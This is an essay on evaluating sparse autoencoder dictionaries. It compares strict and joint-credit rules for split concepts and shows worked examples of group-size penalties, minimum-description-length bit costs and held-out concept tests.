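Researchers disagree about whether a split concept should count as covered. Some consider splitting a fault of the dictionary, while others give several latents joint credit. A rule can also make the answer depend on what the dictionary is for.

### The case against crediting split concepts

Chanin and colleagues take the strict view in an appendix to *Feature Hedging*. They count splitting as negative even when the parts are interpretable, because they want a dictionary to represent general concepts whole.

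This preference makes sense for anyone who reads a dictionary one latent at a time. Someone who wants to know when a model represents US cities needs only one latent if the dictionary has a general latent for them. If the concept has split, they need a complete list of the parts, and they may not notice that one is missing. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent that seems to track US cities but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit. Someone would have to know about this gap before they could fix it by adding the latents for those two cities.

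However, a single latent can match a concept perfectly and still be mixed with another concept. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent autoencoder on artificial data with a parent feature and a child feature that never occurs without the parent. The latent learned mostly the parent but also some of the child, and its cosine similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent. This mixing doesn't make the latent fire on any additional inputs, so its F1 for the parent can still be 1. The strict rule would give it full credit, although editing the parent with the latent's direction would also change the child.

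In Gemma-2-2B, this mixing was much worse in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. Even the widest dictionaries tested, with 65,536 latents, still showed some of it. Splitting tends to get worse in wider dictionaries, so penalizing only splitting favors narrow dictionaries, whose general latents may be mixtures.

### The case for joint credit

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz and colleagues take the permissive view that complementary latents can share credit for a concept. They show the benefit with the concept "horse" in a dictionary of 256 latents. One of the four photographs that most strongly activated the best single latent showed a dog, while the top four for the matched group all showed horses.

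Klotz and colleagues used edited photographs to check whether dictionaries with better matching scores also responded better when a concept was added or removed. For birds, matching scores and responses to edits were positively correlated under every matching method, most strongly for groups chosen with β = 0.5. For everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single latents. Group scores therefore predicted the responses better on both collections, but were of little use on everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues recommend groups of up to three latents, together with the editing test.

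The main objection to joint credit is that a group of latents can match a concept without having anything else in common. Makelov and colleagues point out a similar problem with interpreting single latents: the description with the best precision and recall is a list of the inputs on which the latent fires. A useful description must therefore also be simple, which is harder to define. When they searched for descriptions, they allowed unions of at most 10 names, or 30 for dictionaries trained on web text. Joint credit needs a similar limit on the number of latents in a group, because the group that best matches a concept may be just a list of otherwise unrelated latents.

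### Letting the purpose decide

Someone who wants to detect a known concept has labels and can use them to choose a group of latents. It doesn't matter much whether the grouping came from the dictionary or from the labels, as long as the detector works on new data.

Editing a model may not require interpretable latents. When Makelov and colleagues edited the sentences about Mary and John using dictionaries trained on such sentences, changing two, four or six latents was often enough to change the position. With dictionaries trained on general web text, a statistically significant effect often required 32 or more changes. A group that large could still be useful for control, but few people would call it a readable representation of the attribute.

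Discovery is different because nobody has labels for a concept they haven't thought of yet. A person who finds latents for algebra, geometry and statistics may realize they belong together. But the ten or more position latents in the study by Makelov and colleagues have no visible meaning, so nobody would group them by reading their descriptions. Crediting the dictionary with the concept of position would therefore exaggerate what a person could discover in it.

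Kantamneni and colleagues found labeling errors through a single latent in a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labeled as grammatical. The researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and treated the majority vote as correct. The vote differed from 25% of the original labels.

They then compared this latent with a probe on 128 latents and a dense probe, all fitted to the original labels. On the sentences where the vote disagreed with those labels, the single latent was the most accurate and the dense probe the least, as we would expect if classifiers with more freedom also learn more of the labelers' mistakes. However, all three were about equally accurate overall, so the single latent must have done worse on the other sentences. The dense probe could also identify the suspicious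 labels, so finding them did not require an autoencoder.

A purpose-dependent rule would let two researchers report different coverage for the same dictionary, but they can already do so by choosing different thresholds or group sizes. It seems better to state the purpose and require more of groups meant to help with discovery. For those groups, the important question is whether someone could have formed them without the labels.

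### Comparing the rules

Whichever view one takes, giving credit to groups requires some limits. The table lists eight possible rules.

| Rule | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report the whole curve R(k) | Choosing the k that makes a dictionary look best | Doesn't show which groups are meaningful |
| Require a minimum gain from each latent | Long lists of latents that add very little | Misses concepts split into many small parts |
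| Charge for group size in bits | Adding latents that fit the labels by luck | Allows tiny parts if there is enough data |
| Choose and score groups on separate data | Credit for chance matches | Allows latents that merely occur with the concept |
| Let each latent serve only one concept | Crediting the same few latents with many concepts | Penalizes concepts that really share a part |
| Require each member to be precise | Broad latents that add many false alarms | Excludes concepts that need several latents to fire together |
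| Form groups before seeing the labels | Assembling a group to suit each concept | Misses parts that the clustering method doesn't connect |
| Compare with an untrained dictionary at the same k | Credit for having many latents to combine | May subtract some real information |

A full coverage curve, which plots coverage against group size, shows whether a dictionary needs large groups to do well. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends a similar comparison for probes in general. It considers a probe optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex, and compares representations by the accuracy they allow at each level of complexity.

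*Pareto Probing* also proposes summarizing the optimal probes in one number, the *Pareto hypervolume*, which is finite only if complexity has an upper limit. The equivalent for R(k) is roughly its average over all k up to some maximum. The choice of maximum can determine which dictionary scores higher. Suppose dictionary A covers 50% of concepts at every k, while B covers 30% at k = 1 and 60% from k = 2. A has the higher average if the maximum is 2 (50% against 45%), but B does if it is 5 (54% against 50%). The curve is therefore more informative than the average.

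Researchers should choose k, the firing cut-off and the kind of dictionary using data separate from the final test data, because each choice made on the test data can raise the score by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that picking the best of many autoencoder probes by test score could have made autoencoders look better than the alternatives when they were not.

**Shared latents.** When matching single latents, Klotz and colleagues treat a match to several attributes as a sign that a latent mixes concepts. In a group, the same latent may be a legitimate shared part, such as a latent for yellow in several attributes of a bird. Similarly, an algebra latent should count towards both mathematics and algebra. If sharing were banned, it would count only towards whichever concept was matched to it first. Reporting the number of distinct latents used seems better, because 50 credited concepts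 are more convincing if they use 120 distinct latents than if they use 12.

One rule is to require each latent in the group to have a minimum precision. In the mathematics example, a minimum of 0.8 would allow the three subject latents and "lemma", but exclude numerals, whose precision is 0.44. The same rule would exclude both latents in the striped-breast example, which have precisions of 0.25 and 0.08, even though their overlap is a better detector than either alone. It would also allow the latent for "short" into a group for words that start with S.

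**An untrained comparison.** Klotz and colleagues tested whether scores fall when trained dictionaries are replaced with untrained ones or random activations. Some existing measures failed this check. A measure of how consistent a latent's strongest images are hardly changed, and a measure of how well the autoencoder preserves similarity between images was higher for the untrained dictionary. Their own matching scores fell clearly in both cases, for single latents and for groups of up to three. This doesn't show that every individual match is meaningful, but a coverage measure that failed the check would not be worth using.

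### Charging for size in bits

The *minimum description length* principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, gives a less arbitrary way to decide whether another latent is worth including. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarizes it as saying that the best explanation of data is the shortest description of it. *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* uses a version that adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the data using that model.

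A union of latents can be used to send the labels to someone who already has the dictionary and all its activations. The sender names the latents in the group and then corrects any labels the union gets wrong. A larger group takes more bits to name but may leave fewer mistakes to correct.

Take the mathematics example, with 10,000 tokens, and suppose the dictionary has 16,384 latents. Naming a group takes log₂ of the number of possible groups of that size. This is about 39 bits for three latents and 51 for four, so adding "lemma" to algebra, geometry and statistics costs

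log₂(16,381 / 4) ≈ 12 bits

The division by 4 reflects that the order of the latents doesn't matter.

To price the mistakes, divide the tokens into those on which the union fires and those on which it stays silent. If a set of n tokens contains e exceptions, identifying them takes about

n × H(e/n) bits, with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The union of the three subject latents fires on 975 tokens, of which 75 are not mathematical. It is silent on 9,025, of which 100 are mathematical. The cost is

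975 × H(75/975) + 9,025 × H(100/9,025) ≈ 381 + 793 = 1,174 bits

With "lemma", the union fires on 1,000 tokens and is wrong about 80, and it misses 80 of the 9,000 tokens on which it is silent:

1,000 × H(80/1,000) + 9,000 × H(80/9,000) ≈ 402 + 660 = 1,062 bits

The new latent removes 112 bits from the message and adds 12, so the group should include it. (The sender also has to state the numbers of exceptions, but this takes about the same number of bits for each group.) The next table repeats the calculation for each step, with each part rounded before adding.

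| Group | F1 | Gain in F1 | Bits to name it | Bits for mistakes | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.563 | 0.563 | 14 | 3,352 | 3,366 |
| + geometry | 0.807 | 0.244 | 27 | 2,113 | 2,140 |
| + statistics | 0.911 | 0.104 | 39 | 1,174 | 1,213 |
| + "lemma" | 0.920 | 0.009 | 51 | 1,062 | 1,113 |
| + numerals | 0.660 | −0.260 | 63 | 2,192 | 2,255 |

If each latent must raise F1 by more than 0.03, the group has three latents, because "lemma" adds only 0.009. The group has four if latents are added until F1 stops rising, or if the group with the lowest total number of bits is chosen. All three rules exclude numerals. Mathematics counts as covered under all three at a coverage threshold of 0.9, so the choice of rule here affects only the reported group size.

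The result of the bit calculation depends on the sample size. If the sample had only 1,000 tokens in the same proportions, adding "lemma" would save about 11 bits but require 12, so the calculation would exclude it from the group. In a sample of a million tokens, adding it would save more than 11,000 bits. Requiring a minimum gain in F1 gives the same result for all three samples.

A penalty in bits for each added latent therefore works well for excluding latents that match only by luck, but poorly for keeping groups short. In the sample of 10,000 tokens, a latent with no false alarms would be worth adding to the three subject latents if it fired on just two mathematical tokens that they miss. In a dictionary with one latent per word, a large enough sample would justify adding the latents for almost every word on a concept's list. Keeping a group short enough for people to read also requires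 a minimum gain or a maximum k.

A probe's description length must also account for its weights. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes two standard ways to compute description length for neural networks. One adds a penalty for how far the fitted weights depart from a prior distribution. The other, called *online* or *prequential* coding, predicts each label using only the earlier labels, so it doesn't need to describe the weights. Encoding a label that had probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits if the probe gave the label a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits if it gave 0.1.

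With online coding, a probe's early mistakes add to the description length, even if the probe becomes very accurate after many examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* reports that description length gives more stable results than standard probes.

To compute the online code for a k-sparse probe, the researcher should choose the latents again at each step, using only the labels seen so far. If the researcher instead chooses the k latents once using all the labels, the early predictions benefit from labels the probe should not have seen yet. The code length would then account for fitting the weights but not for searching the dictionary, even though the choice of latents often gives the probe most of its freedom to fit the labels.

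### Leaving out part of the concept

None of these calculations shows whether a group represents mathematics in general or only the kinds of mathematics in the labeled data. A researcher could test this by leaving out one part of the concept while choosing the group. For topology, the test would work as follows:

1. Remove every topology passage from the data used to choose the group and fit any weights or cut-offs. The passages must be absent, not labeled as non-mathematical.
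2. Choose the group using algebra, geometry, statistics and ordinary negative examples.
3. Measure how often the group fires on topology passages.
4. Compare this with how often it fires on an unrelated subject that was also left out, such as philosophy.

The comparison with philosophy is needed because a probe that works by elimination would fire on both subjects.

Suppose there are 200 passages on topology and 200 on philosophy. A general mathematics latent might fire on 180 of the topology passages and 6 of the philosophy passages, which would be good evidence of a general concept. A union of the algebra, geometry and statistics latents might fire on only 24 of the topology passages and 8 of the philosophy passages. The union probably fires on topology passages only when they also involve geometry.

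In the second case, the dictionary may still have an excellent topology latent, but the group would leave it out because the researcher never supplied a topology example. Such a failure shows that the labels determined which parts of mathematics were grouped together, but it doesn't show that the dictionary lacks any of them.

A group formed without labels could pass even if mathematics has split completely. Suppose a clustering method has already put the topology latent in the same cluster as the algebra, geometry and statistics latents. A researcher who picks that cluster using those three subjects will also detect topology. The cluster would then deserve more credit than a union of the same latents chosen using labels, because the researcher could have found it without knowing about topology. A cluster of unrelated latents might also fire on topology, but it should then fire on philosophy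 too.

The choice of parts affects how hard the test is. A test that leaves out topology is easier to pass than one that leaves out statistics if topology passages contain more geometry vocabulary than statistics passages do. Leaving out each part in turn and reporting all the results could reduce this problem, but it requires labels for the parts as well as the whole, which many concept lists don't have.

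Some existing tests come close to this. In the first-letter study, each unseen test word was a small held-out part of the concept. The French test of the "living room" latents held out a whole language, and the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. Kantamneni and colleagues also translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent responded more strongly to the English phrase than to any translation. So the English test alone would have justified crediting the dictionary with the English phrase, but not with the idea of a living room regardless of language.
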